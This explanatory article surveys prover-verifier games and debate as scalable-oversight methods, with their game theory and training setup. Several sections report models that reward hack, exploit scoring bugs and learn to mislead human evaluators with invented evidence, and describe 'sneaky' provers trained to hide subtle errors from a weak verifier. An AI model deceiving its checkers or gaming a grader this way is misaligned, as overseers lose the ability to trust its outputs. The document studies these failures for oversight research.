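# Prover-verifier games for legible language model outputs, compared with debate

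## Checking the work of a model that knows more than its checker

Prover-verifier games train a strong language model, the prover, to write solutions that a much smaller, weaker model, the verifier, can check. The verifier scores each solution for correctness. At OpenAI, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues applied the method to grade-school mathematics (*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, 2024) and found that it also helped hurried people check the solutions, though it sacrificed some accuracy. Debate, an older proposal, has two models argue against each other before a weaker judge. Both are approaches to scalable oversight, which Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) describes as the problem of supervising systems that may be better than people at most of the skills a task calls for.

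Tasks vary in how hard they are for people to check. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) begins with tasks that people can do themselves and can therefore demonstrate to a machine. It then moves to tasks that people cannot do but can judge by the result, such as a simulated robot's backflip. The hardest tasks have answers that people cannot judge even with an explanation, because the flaw is too subtle or the behaviour too hard to follow. Most oversight methods depend on checking being easier than doing, as it is with a sudoku. This is less clearly true of a large program. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) gives the example of models that write millions of lines of code too complicated for people to parse, so that nobody could easily tell whether the models were acting as intended.

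Researchers cannot yet experiment on systems that outperform people at everything, so they often use a weak model as the overseer and a stronger one as the system being overseen. Kirchner and colleagues give two practical reasons for this. A small model can check far more solutions than people can, and experimenters can adjust the gap between prover and verifier. The substitution assumes that a small model checks work much as a person does, but it may overlook different errors than a tired person would, so a solution that suits one may not suit the other.

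### Training on a grader's score

A checker's weaknesses matter most in reinforcement learning. The model produces several answers to a question, a grader scores each one, and the training algorithm makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. If there is an answer key, the grader can be a short program that compares final answers. Otherwise, it is usually a substitute for human judgement. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict people's ratings, and then use its predictions as scores. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, another language model supplies the scores.

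Reward hacking occurs when a model raises its score by exploiting the grader's errors instead of doing the task. Rogero's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2026) recalls an early example in which a boat in a virtual race sped in circles collecting power-ups and never completed the course. Some cases are harmless. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) concerns a run of models that put goblins and gremlins into more and more of their metaphors. According to Rogero, a reward model for a "nerdy" persona had given higher scores to answers that mentioned such creatures. Other cases are more serious. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes leading models that exploited bugs in scoring code to get impossibly high marks, even though the same models, when asked, showed that they knew the users did not want this.

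A model trained to write convincing answers can exploit its reader's weaknesses. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small models on reading-comprehension questions and programming problems, then gave people three minutes to judge each answer to a question and ten to judge each program. Training raised the share of outputs that people approved by 6.0 or 9.4 percentage points on the reading questions, depending on the reward model, and by 14.3 points on the programs, but correctness barely changed. Among wrong answers to the reading questions, the share that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with the other. The trained models cherry-picked or invented evidence, and wrote programs that failed in places but passed every test the evaluators thought to write.

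The programming half of that experiment used a coarse reward, giving a program full marks for passing the two simplest tests available. Wen and colleagues chose it because their evaluators, left to themselves, wrote only a couple of simple tests per program, but it made it easy for incorrect programs to earn full marks. The size of the effect may therefore be a poor guide to other systems. Its direction has held up with stronger models. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model from Google's Gemini family against a weaker judge and found that the judge's scores rose while the share of correct answers fell.

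Training a model against a grader removes the mistakes that the grader penalises and leaves the ones it misses, so the remaining errors are a biased sample. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that errors in AI-written research are similarly concentrated among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. A checker's accuracy on ordinary solutions is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on solutions from a model trained against it.

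### One problem, two solutions

A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps that a language model writes before its final answer. Writing these steps tends to make the answer more accurate, and it can also give a reader something to check. In the experiments of Kenton and colleagues, the chain of thought stays private and the judge sees a separate response. Kirchner and colleagues instead trained the model to write its chain of thought as the solution that the verifier reads.

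OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), the company's announcement of the method, illustrates it with a word problem. Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. How old is the father? The helpful solution multiplies 3 by 3 to get Shawna's age, 9, and then 5 by 9 to get 45. A sneaky solution from the first round of training takes the same steps in almost the same words but ends by stating that 5 times 9 equals 36.

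Legibility, in this literature, means how easily a reader can tell from a written solution whether it is right. Kirchner and colleagues measured it by how accurately people judged solutions under a time limit. A wrong solution can therefore be legible, since anyone who redoes the last multiplication will quickly reject 36. The number 36 without any steps would be less legible, because the reader would have to solve the problem to judge it. Legibility also depends only on the text. The model may have reached its answer by a different route, and Kirchner and colleagues use the term "explainability" for the separate matter of explaining how it got there.

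Prover-verifier training relies on a correctness label, a trusted record of whether the final answer matches the key. The label marks 45 as right and 36 as wrong, regardless of the steps. A solution that added 6 to Aliya's age to get Shawna's would also end at 45 and count as correct.

### Completeness and soundness

Theoretical computer science also studies how a weak checker can deal with a strong, untrustworthy informant. In *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems* (1985), Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff described interactive proofs, in which the recipient, called the verifier, must actively question the prover. The prover has unlimited computing power, while the verifier has little and typically chooses its questions partly at random.

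A good interactive proof has two properties. Completeness means that an honest prover can get a true statement accepted. Soundness means that no prover, whatever its strategy, can get a false statement accepted except with small probability. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (2026) defines a completeness error as rejecting an honest proof of a true statement, and a soundness error as accepting a false statement. Either property is trivial to achieve alone, because a verifier that accepts everything is complete and one that rejects everything is sound.

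Kirchner and colleagues apply both terms to language models and define checkability, their formal counterpart of legibility, as the combination of the two. Completeness now requires the helpful prover to write correct solutions and the verifier to accept them, so the solution ending in 45 must pass. Soundness requires the verifier to reject every incorrect solution from any prover of the same model class, including the solution ending in 36 and every subtler fake that such a model could produce.

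Soundness is much harder to establish than completeness because it must hold against every prover. An experimenter can estimate completeness by collecting the helpful prover's solutions and counting how many are both correct and accepted. To test soundness, the experimenter has to attack the verifier, and a failed attack doesn't rule out that another would succeed. Kirchner and colleagues therefore settle for an approximate version of soundness, which requires only a low rate of false acceptances under a limited set of attacks.

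The analogy with interactive proofs is weaker here than the shared vocabulary suggests. In an interactive proof, the verifier's chance of error comes from its random choices, so it can reduce that chance by repeating the procedure with new ones. A trained verifier's errors come largely from what it has failed to learn. If it gives a high score to text stating that 5 times 9 equals 36, scoring the same text again will not correct the mistake.

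### Prover-verifier training, debate and consultancy

In prover-verifier training, experimenters first train the verifier on solutions labeled correct or incorrect. They then train the prover to write solutions that the verifier scores highly, rewarding only correct ones when the prover is told to be helpful and only incorrect ones when it is told to be sneaky. They add the sneaky solutions to the verifier's next round of training, so that tricks that worked once should stop working, and repeat the cycle. OpenAI used a verifier with roughly a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute, the computation used in the first and largest stage of training.

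In debate, the judge sees arguments from opposing sides. Irving and colleagues proposed a zero-sum game in which two models each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, after which a human judge picks the winner. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as a question for experiments. In a common variant, one model proposes a solution and the other, the critic, argues that it is wrong. To refute the claim that the father is 36, a critic would only have to point to the last line.

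In consultancy, a single expert argues for one answer and responds to the judge, with no opposing debater. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as a baseline for debate, with the expert assigned the wrong answer half of the time. This baseline is deliberately harsh, since a model free to choose its own answer might well be right more often. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) prefer a milder form, open consultancy, in which the model defends whatever answer it arrived at. Consultancy is also closer than debate to how people use these systems. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that the overseer of a deployed model is often one person deciding whether to accept one model's answer. Kirchner and colleagues place their method nearer to consultancy than to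 debate because their verifier never sees the helpful and the sneaky solution side by side.

### Two questions

Elasky and colleagues write that prover-verifier games and debate both start from the idea that an adversary improves oversight, but that prover-verifier games use a "single-agent" setting and train for legible reasoning rather than true conclusions.

Legible reasoning does not always make a conclusion trustworthy. The training reward does link legibility to truthfulness, because the helpful prover earns nothing for a clear solution with the wrong answer. But the answer key is available only in training. Someone who later gives the model a new problem has only the text to judge, so how far they can trust a clear solution depends on which errors they would catch. If they would notice any mistake, finding none is strong evidence that the answer is right. If they reliably miss certain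 mistakes, clear writing may make them more confident without making the answer more likely to be right.

The other question is whether an opponent helps when developers are training one model to answer alone. "Single-agent" here describes what the grader sees, not the number of networks. The helpful and sneaky provers of Kirchner and colleagues are one language model with two prompts, and Kenton and colleagues likewise trained one model both to write solutions and to criticize them. But a verifier scoring the solution that ends in 36 reads only that solution, whereas a judge in a debate also reads the critic's objection before giving a score. The sneaky prover affects the verifier only by supplying material for its later training, and it never replies to the solution under review.

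Irving and colleagues note that after training, debate models can state their answers without holding the debate. A user would then read one unopposed answer, as with a prover, and would benefit from the opponent only if training against it had improved that answer.

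## The game between prover and verifier, and why the verifier must move first

Kirchner and colleagues adapted their method from a simpler game about yes-or-no questions. In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained two small neural networks to play it. The prover sees the whole problem and sends the verifier a single message. The verifier, which is too limited to solve the problem alone, reads the message and answers yes or no. In one task, the verifier must decide whether a small picture contains a blue plus sign. It can inspect only part of the picture, so it needs the prover to tell it where to look.

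Training rewards the verifier for answering correctly and the prover for getting the verifier to answer "yes", whether or not that is correct. If the picture contains a blue plus, a "yes" earns both networks a reward, so the prover does best by helping the verifier and pointing to the plus. If there is no blue plus, the prover can earn its reward only by deceiving the verifier, so the same goal makes it an adversary.

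Each network learns by reducing a loss, a number that measures how far it is from its goal. Write x for the problem, z for the prover's message and y for the right answer, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Write p(y | x, z) for the probability that the verifier gives to the answer y after seeing the problem and the message. With E for the average over problems, the losses are:

Verifier's loss = E[−log p(y | x, z)]

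Prover's loss = E[−log p(1 | x, z)]

The negative logarithm is zero when the probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability falls towards 0. The only difference between the formulas is that the second replaces the right answer y with a fixed 1.

Anil and colleagues hoped that the verifier would learn a checking method that is complete and sound in the sense used for interactive proofs, but with no allowance for error. In the picture task, a verifier has both properties if it checks the location the prover gives and outputs "yes" only if a blue plus is there. Irving and colleagues expected competition between debaters to make debate robust, whereas Anil and colleagues used a single prover and wanted a protocol, a shared convention for what counts as proof, to emerge from the game.

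### Eight orders of play

Whether the players have a reason to settle on such a protocol depends on the order in which they commit to their strategies. A strategy is a rule for responding to any problem, which for a neural network means its weights. Anil and colleagues varied when each player fixes its strategy and when the players learn the problem. There are eight possible orders, including those in which the prover and verifier choose simultaneously.

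When both players choose at the same time, the natural solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on by changing only its own. When one player commits first, the solution is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the follower makes its best response to the leader's strategy and the leader chooses with that response in mind. In a verifier-leading equilibrium, the verifier commits to a way of judging messages and the prover then adapts to it.

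| Order of play | Is every complete and sound protocol an equilibrium? | Is every equilibrium complete and sound? | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier, prover, problem | Yes | Yes | None |
| Verifier, problem, prover | Yes | Yes | None |
| Prover and verifier together, problem | Yes | No | Coordination problem |
| Prover, verifier, problem | No | No | Flood-the-zone |
| Prover, problem, verifier | No | No | Trivial verifier |
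| Problem, prover and verifier together | No | No | Trivial verifier |
| Problem, prover, verifier | No | No | Trivial verifier |
| Problem, verifier, prover | No | No | Trivial verifier |

Whenever the verifier sees the problem before choosing its strategy, the result is a trivial verifier. Its strategy only has to work for that one problem, so it can reach zero loss by always saying "yes" or always saying "no", without learning how to check a solution.

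The flood-the-zone failure occurs when the prover commits first. Anil and colleagues demonstrate it with a small problem in which the right answer is a hidden bit, 0 or 1 with equal chance, and the verifier sees only the prover's message. The prover can either always reveal the bit or always send the same blank message. Suppose, to keep the numbers finite, that the verifier never gives either answer a probability below 1%. If the prover reveals the bit, the verifier's best response is to give "yes" a probability of 99% when the bit is 1 and 1% when it is 0, and the prover's average loss is about 2.31. If the prover sends blanks, the verifier can do no better than 50% each time, and the prover's loss is only 0.69, so the prover chooses to send blanks. In the original proof, the verifier can be completely certain, which makes the loss from revealing the bit infinite. The failure is named after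 a disinformation tactic of putting out so much material that people cannot tell what is true.

Suppose instead that the verifier moves first and commits to a rule that assigns "yes" a probability of 99% if the message reveals a 1 and 1% otherwise. The prover's loss from revealing the bit is still 2.31, but its loss from sending blanks is now 4.61, because the verifier no longer assigns "yes" 50% when the message is blank. The prover therefore does best to reveal the bit, and the verifier, foreseeing this, does best to adopt the strict rule.

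Simultaneous play has a milder defect. A complete and sound protocol is always an equilibrium, but so is a pair of strategies in which the prover sends blanks and the verifier ignores them. Neither player gains by changing strategy alone, because the verifier would ignore any information the prover sent, and the blanks contain none. A verifier that moves first can escape this coordination problem by requiring proof, since the prover will respond by supplying it.

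Anil and colleagues prove that, in the two orders where the verifier moves first, the equilibria are exactly the complete and sound protocols. In a complete and sound protocol, the verifier's loss is already zero and the prover already gets every yes that it can, so neither has a reason to change. Conversely, suppose the verifier gives some weight to a rule that is incomplete or unsound. That rule will produce a wrong answer on some problem, so the verifier's loss is above zero, and it could have done better by committing to a complete and sound rule. The argument assumes that such a rule is available to the verifier and that it never makes errors. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) shows that the equivalence can fail when even a valid protocol sometimes accepts a false statement.

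A leader that commits first can still be exploited if it chooses its commitment badly. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) points out that training against an ordinary reward model has the same order of moves. The designer of the reward model leads, the language model follows, and reward hacking is the follower's best response to a badly specified reward model. The designer usually doesn't anticipate this response. In *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026), the leader does, choosing a reward model for the behaviour it will induce, even if that reward model differs from the user's actual preferences. Not every oversight game needs the checker to lead. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), the prover leads, because the method for constructing its opponent works only once the prover's strategy is fixed.

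### Two toy tasks and a frozen verifier

Anil and colleagues tested the game on a larger version of the hidden-bit problem and on the search for a blue plus. In the first task, the prover chose among 16 tokens but could not send "1" when the bit was 0 or "0" when the bit was 1. The other 14 tokens carried no guarantee. After about 400 training steps, the verifier learned the right protocol, which is to say yes only to a "1". This agrees with their proof that, for this task, gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights in small steps, reaches the right protocol if both networks learn simultaneously and the verifier learns much faster. If the prover leads, gradient descent instead reaches a protocol with uninformative messages.

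The second task used pictures of 10 by 10 pixels, each containing one plus of 3 by 3 pixels in one of two colours. The prover sent a list of 32 numbers, which the verifier used to decide where to point four movable windows. The networks learned to exchange coordinates without being told to. The prover sent the position of the blue plus if there was one, and otherwise sent the position of the patch that looked most like one, which the verifier rejected.

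The verifier could have reached high accuracy in training without checking anything, by learning a "tell", a feature of the prover's messages that happened to differ between true and false cases. So Anil and colleagues froze the verifier and attacked it in two ways. They first continued to train the prover against it. They then dropped the prover and used a powerful optimisation algorithm to adjust the messages themselves, number by number, to push the verifier towards a yes. Under either attack, the verifier could no longer rely on a tell it had learned in training. For comparison, they trained a second verifier with a fully cooperative prover, which always argued for the right answer.

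On both tasks, both verifiers said yes to every true case. They differed completely on the false ones. The verifier from the prover-verifier game rejected all the false cases in the hidden-bit task. In the picture task it rejected all of them when facing the retrained prover and 99% when facing the optimised messages. The verifier from cooperative training rejected none in either task. (The results appear under the heading "precision", but the accompanying captions call them specificity, the share of false cases rejected, and only that reading fits: on evenly balanced cases, a verifier that accepts everything has a precision of 50%.)

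The comparison isolates the adversary's contribution. A verifier trained only with an honest prover learned to believe messages, and nothing in its training penalised this. The evidence that adversarial training reliably fixes the problem is weaker. For the picture task, Anil and colleagues reported the best of four runs, at the point where the verifier did best against optimised messages, and its performance fluctuated throughout training. The 99% therefore shows what the game can produce, but is little evidence of what a typical run would produce. Anil and colleagues also note that their attacks may have missed convincing false messages.

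Anil and colleagues updated the two networks in turn to look for a Nash equilibrium, rather than imposing the verifier-first order directly. Imposing it would have meant calculating how the prover would respond to every small change in the verifier, which takes a lot of computation. They used the attacks on the frozen verifier to check whether the equilibrium was also a verifier-leading one. This search can end in the coordination problem, where the verifier ignores the prover. To make that less likely, they gave the prover some early training in solving the problem itself, so that its first messages would contain useful information. They also found that it helped to update the verifier several times for each update of the prover.

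### From yes or no to written solutions

A mathematics problem such as the one about Shawna's father needs more than a yes or no, so the prover has to choose an answer as well as argue for it. Kirchner and colleagues therefore changed the verifier to read a problem together with a proposed solution and score, from 0 to 1, how likely the solution is to be correct. This score is the solution's convincingness. The prover in the older game always argued for "yes", so its incentive was to argue for a correct or an incorrect answer depending on the truth. Since the prover no longer has a fixed answer to defend, its assigned role, helpful or sneaky, now sets that incentive.

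For each problem, let h be the solution that the prover writes in its helpful role and s the one it writes in its sneaky role. Let v(h) and v(s) be the verifier's scores. Let c(h) and c(s) be the correctness labels, 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one. The two players' utilities, which they try to make as large as possible, are:

Verifier's utility = −½ E[l(v(h), c(h))] − ½ E[l(v(s), c(s))]

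Prover's utility = ½ E[r(v(h), c(h))] + ½ E[r(v(s), 1 − c(s))]

The loss l is zero only when the score equals the label. One example is cross-entropy, the same negative logarithm that Anil and colleagues used. The verifier therefore does best by scoring correct solutions 1 and incorrect ones 0, whichever role produced them. In the prover's utility, the reward r depends on the score and on whether the solution fits the role. For the sneaky role, 1 − c(s) reverses the label, so a wrong answer counts as fitting.

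Kirchner and colleagues place two conditions on r:

- Any solution that fits the prover's role earns more than any solution that does not, whatever their scores.
- Of two solutions that fit the role, the one with the higher score earns more.

A reward of 1 plus the score for solutions that fit, and 0 for the rest, meets both conditions. A reward equal to the score alone violates the first condition, because it gives a convincing wrong solution the same reward as an equally convincing right one. A model trained against an ordinary reward model is rewarded this way. The reward that worked best in training also departs from the conditions, because it penalises every solution with a below-average score.

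### Theorem 1 and its proof

Theorem 1 of Kirchner and colleagues connects this game to checkability. It states that a verifier and a helpful prover are complete and sound exactly when they form part of a verifier-leading Stackelberg equilibrium. Complete and sound means that the helpful prover solves every problem correctly, and that the verifier gives each of those solutions a score of 1 and every incorrect solution a score of 0. The theorem allows the prover to be any fixed mapping from problems to solutions, and assumes that every problem has at least one correct and one incorrect solution.

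One half of the proof starts from a complete and sound pair. The helpful prover writes correct solutions that score 1, which is the most it can earn. Soundness ensures that every incorrect solution scores 0, so the sneaky prover cannot gain by switching to another incorrect solution, and by the first condition on the reward it would earn less from a correct one. The verifier gives 1 to every correct solution it receives and 0 to every incorrect one, so its loss is at its minimum of zero. No player can gain by changing strategy, so the three strategies form an equilibrium.

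The other half starts from an equilibrium. The verifier must have zero loss there, since as leader it could always have committed to scoring every solution correctly. Suppose that completeness fails on some problem. If the helpful prover's solution is wrong, the prover could earn more by switching to a correct one, which contradicts equilibrium. If the solution is right but scores below 1, the verifier has some loss after all. (The printed proof considers only a score of exactly 0 at this step, but the same argument covers every score below 1.)

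Proving soundness takes one more step. Suppose some incorrect solution scores above 0 at equilibrium. If the sneaky prover is submitting a different incorrect solution, that solution must score 0 because the verifier has no loss, so the prover would gain by switching to the one with the higher score. If it is submitting a correct solution, any incorrect one would earn it more. In both cases the prover is not making its best response, which contradicts the assumption of equilibrium.

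This last step explains why a sneaky prover is useful. The verifier's loss counts only two solutions to each problem, the helpful one and the sneaky one, but the theorem concerns every possible incorrect solution. If the sneaky prover always finds the highest-scoring incorrect solution, and that solution scores 0, then all other incorrect solutions also score 0.

### A clear solution, an obscure one and a wrong one

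A small example shows how the game can favour clear writing. Suppose that the problem about Shawna's father has just three possible solutions. Solution A clearly sets out the two multiplications and reaches the correct answer, 45. Solution B also reaches 45, but its reasoning is too obscure for the verifier to follow. Solution C is wrong and obscure in the same way, so the verifier cannot distinguish it from B and must give both the same score.

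Suppose the verifier commits to scores of 1 for A, 0 for B and 0 for C. With the simple reward above, the helpful prover earns 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C, so it submits A. The sneaky prover earns 1 for C and 0 for the others, so it submits C. The verifier has scored the correct submission 1 and the incorrect one 0, so its loss is zero. Its score for B is wrong, but this doesn't affect the loss because neither prover submits B.

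Now suppose that the helpful prover submits B instead. The verifier receives B from one role and C from the other and must give both the same score, w. Its average cross-entropy loss, −½ log w − ½ log(1 − w), is smallest when w is ½, where it equals log 2, or about 0.693. The verifier therefore does better to commit to scores that steer the helpful prover towards A.

| Scores for A, B and C | Helpful prover submits | Sneaky prover submits | Verifier's loss |
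|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | A | C | 0 |
| 0, ½, ½ | B | C | 0.693 |
| 1, 1, 0 (beyond this verifier) | A or B | C | 0 |

Training for correctness alone would reward A and B equally, since both end at 45, so nothing would stop the model from drifting towards B. Removing the sneaky role from the game would not help either. If the verifier received only the helpful prover's correct solutions, it could score everything 1 without loss, and the prover would again have no reason to prefer A. Because the sneaky prover can produce solutions like C, the verifier risks a higher loss if it scores obscure solutions highly. It therefore learns to score them lower, which rewards the helpful prover for writing clearly.

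### What the theorem leaves out

The third row of the table shows what happens if the verifier can tell B from C. The verifier scores both correct solutions 1 and the wrong one 0, so it is a perfect classifier and satisfies completeness and soundness. But the helpful prover now earns the same for A and B, and may submit either. The outcome is an equilibrium, as Theorem 1 requires, but the solution may still be unreadable to a person.

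Theorem 1 does not rule this out, because Kirchner and colleagues place no limit on the verifier's ability. Their proof takes as given that the verifier's loss is zero in equilibrium. Kim and Lee (2026) give the reason in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, in a proof for a related game. A perfect classifier would have zero loss, so a verifier that moves first can always reach zero. They add that the equilibrium verifier need not be a perfect classifier. The scores of 1, 0 and 0 are an example. Both kinds of verifier are possible in equilibrium, but only the weaker one gives the prover a reason to prefer A. Any pressure towards legibility must therefore come from the verifier's weakness, which the theorem does not model. Only experiments can settle whether a small model's weaknesses resemble a person's closely enough for that pressure to be useful.

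A weak verifier makes it necessary again to assume, as Anil and colleagues did explicitly, that the verifier is able to use some complete and sound way of checking. If A is removed from the example, this assumption fails. The helpful prover has to submit B, the sneaky prover submits C, and the verifier can do no better than give both a score of ½. No one can gain by changing strategy, so this is an equilibrium, but it is neither complete nor sound. The same may be true of every problem whose only correct solutions are too hard for the verifier to check. If a complete and sound rule is available to a weak verifier, the proof of Theorem 1 still works, because such a rule guarantees zero loss just as the perfect classifier does.

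The assumption about the prover is equally generous. If the sneaky prover can be any function, it will find every wrong solution that the verifier would accept, whereas a real language model finds only some of them. The helpful prover is assumed to find a correct solution to every problem. Kim and Lee object to making this part of completeness. A model may well get some problems wrong while giving correct, checkable solutions to others, but under the definition in Theorem 1 a single wrong answer would make the model uncheckable, even if the verifier caught the mistake. Kim and Lee would require only that the verifier accept the prover's solution whenever it is correct.

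The theorem also depends on a loss of exactly zero. An average loss of zero means the verifier makes no error on any problem that can occur, but a very small loss does not guarantee this. If a verifier gives a sneaky solution a score of 0.99, cross-entropy adds about 2.3 to the loss on that problem, since each role counts for half. The average loss could therefore be 0.001 even if the verifier were fooled this badly on about one problem in 2,300. A developer who cares about rare failures would learn little from the average, and Anil and colleagues warn that systems deployed before the game reaches equilibrium could behave unexpectedly.

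Training is also not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, 2026) proves that an algorithm converges for a different Stackelberg game, in which two opposing policies search for comparisons on which reward models disagree. The proof covers the tabular case, where the algorithm can adjust each probability in a strategy separately, and the paper offers an analogous method for neural networks. Kirchner and colleagues say they have no formal guarantee of finding a Stackelberg equilibrium efficiently with neural networks. They train each player in turn while holding the other fixed, and aim for an approximate local equilibrium, where neither player could gain much from a small change to its strategy. A verifier trained this way learns from tricks that earlier provers have used, whereas the leader in the theorem chooses its scores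 by anticipating every trick a prover could try.

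## How the game is trained with language models

Kirchner and colleagues run the game in rounds. In each round, they train the verifier and then the prover. Both models are from OpenAI's GPT-4 family and start with light training on mathematical text, including human-written proofs, which teaches them the expected format.

### Problems and answer keys

The problems build on GSM8K, a collection of 8,500 human-written grade-school word problems that Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. Each takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic to solve. About 7,500 are for training and 1,000 for testing. Cobbe and colleagues estimate that fewer than 2% contain serious errors.

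Kirchner and colleagues added about 100,000 synthetic problems to study how training unfolds without running short of data. For *TinyGSM*, Liu, Bubeck and colleagues (2023) similarly had GPT-3.5 write variants of GSM8K problems, each with a short Python program that computes the answer. They discarded variants that were too short or contained no numbers, and those whose programs would not run. They could not check whether the remaining answers were right, because they had no trusted answer key. Keeping only problems on which repeated attempts agreed would have removed the hard ones, because GPT-3.5 was consistent mainly on easy problems.

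Synthetic problems can therefore come with wrong answer keys. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge this risk, but a preliminary analysis found no significant difference in accuracy between verifiers trained on real and on synthetic problems. Random grading errors may do limited harm in ordinary reinforcement learning. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of automatic graders, considers training that compares each answer with others to the same question. In this kind of training, grading errors multiply the useful signal by 1 minus the sum of two rates, the share of wrong answers accepted and the share of right answers rejected. If both rates are 3%, 94% of the signal remains.

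In a prover-verifier game, a wrong answer in the answer key also reverses the roles of the helpful and sneaky provers on that problem. The sneaky prover can earn its reward by solving the problem correctly, and the next verifier learns to reject that solution. A few such problems would hardly change a verifier's average accuracy, so comparing averages is a weak way to detect them.

A program built on SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics, labels each solution by comparing its final answer with the answer key. This method accepts right answers reached through flawed steps, which may be a grading error, depending on the designer's aim. *Checking the Checkers* classes such an answer as a false positive if the reward is supposed to reflect valid reasoning.

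Kirchner and colleagues then split the problems randomly in half, using one half to train the verifier and the other to train the prover. A verifier can learn the answers to its training problems instead of learning to judge reasoning. Cobbe and colleagues thought this risk was greatest with small datasets. Because of the split, the verifier scores the prover's work on problems that the verifier was not trained on during the game.

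### Training the verifier

Before the first round, the untrained prover sees two worked examples and writes several solutions to each problem, some of which are wrong because of ordinary mistakes. The verifier reads a problem x with a solution z and produces a score V(x, z). This score can be any number, whereas the theory limits scores to between 0 and 1.

The verifier learns from pairs of solutions to the same problem. Its loss uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns the difference between two scores into a probability. Write z⁺ for a correct solution, z⁻ for an incorrect one, and σ(d) for 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ), which rises from 0 to 1 as the difference d grows. For such pairs, the loss is:

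Verifier's loss = E[−log σ(V(x, z⁺) − V(x, z⁻))] + λ E[V(x, z)²]

If the correct solution scores 1 and the incorrect one −1, the difference is 2, which the model converts into an 88% probability that the correct one ranks higher. The first term is then about 0.13. If the scores are the other way round, the probability falls to 12% and the term rises to 2.13. A pair with two correct or two incorrect solutions adds the same constant whatever the scores, so the verifier learns nothing about ranking from it. (The formula that Kirchner and colleagues print lacks the minus sign before the logarithm. Minimising it as printed would teach the verifier to prefer wrong solutions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the standard form, with the minus sign.)

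The second term is a regulariser, an addition to the loss that keeps the scores near zero. The first term depends only on the difference between scores, so scores of 11 and 9 give it the same value as 1 and −1. The regulariser adds a small multiple, λ, of the average squared score, which is 101 for the first pair and 1 for the second. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) instead shifts all of a reward model's scores once, so that human-written demonstrations average zero.

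In preliminary experiments, Kirchner and colleagues found that cross-entropy on single solutions led to much the same training behaviour, and they chose the comparison loss for engineering convenience. Kim and Lee used cross-entropy when they reproduced the method with openly available models, a verifier of 1.5 billion parameters and a prover of 7 billion. The choice of loss does affect what a score means, because a verifier trained on comparisons ranks solutions to one problem, and its score is not a probability that a solution is right. Using it to accept or reject a single solution would require choosing a threshold.

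### Keeping old tricks in the data

A verifier trained only on ordinary mistakes is easy to fool. Cobbe and colleagues had a verifier choose the best of many solutions to each problem. Accuracy rose as they added candidates, up to about 400, and then fell. They suggest that a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that fools the verifier, even though they had not trained the model writing the solutions to do this. They also found that a small verifier worked well on a much larger model's solutions, and suspected that it relied on coarse rules of thumb suited to that model's writing. Such rules may fail on solutions written differently.

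From the second round onwards, Kirchner and colleagues replace some of the original solutions with ones from provers trained in earlier rounds. Each earlier round supplies an equal share, and each prover contributes equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions. The number of solutions per problem and the amount of verifier training stay constant, so later verifiers do not get more data than earlier ones.

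Both models restart from their original weights each round, and only the mixture of solutions used to train the verifier changes. A new verifier can therefore be trained to detect an old trick only if the mixture still contains examples of it. If the mixture held only the latest prover's solutions, a trick from the first round might succeed again in the fourth.

The mixture has to balance old tricks against new ones. In their own variant of the game, Kim and Lee double the weight of each successive round, so with solutions from four stages, the newest make up 8/15 of the data and the oldest 1/15. Kirchner and colleagues describe the mixing proportions as the main setting they tuned. They chose them by checking whether one size of verifier became more robust from round to round, so growing robustness in that configuration is partly a result of selection. Other configurations, or attacks that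 weren't used in the tuning, provide a fairer test.

OpenAI's sneaky solutions to the problem about Shawna's father show how the errors can change between rounds. The round 1 solution, which ends in 36, contains an error that anyone who knows the multiplication table can spot. In round 3, the arithmetic is right, but the solution makes Shawna five times as old as Aliya instead of three times, which gives 15 for her age and 75 for her father's. A reader has to compare the solution with the problem's wording to find the mistake.

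### Training the prover in two roles

For each training problem, the prover receives the helpful or the sneaky role with equal probability. Both prompts ask for a detailed explanation of every step, followed by the answer. The sneaky prompt also says that "dishonest mode" is active and asks for a subtle flaw that changes the answer, supposedly as a study aid. It tells the model not to point out the flaw and warns of negative feedback if the flaw is too obvious or doesn't change the answer.

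Kim and Lee's prompt is more direct. It states that the model is playing a game against a verifier, and it includes the right answer. Without the answer, a sneaky prover has to work out, at least implicitly, which answer to avoid, and Kim and Lee found training too slow in that case. Kirchner and colleagues did not give their prover the answer.

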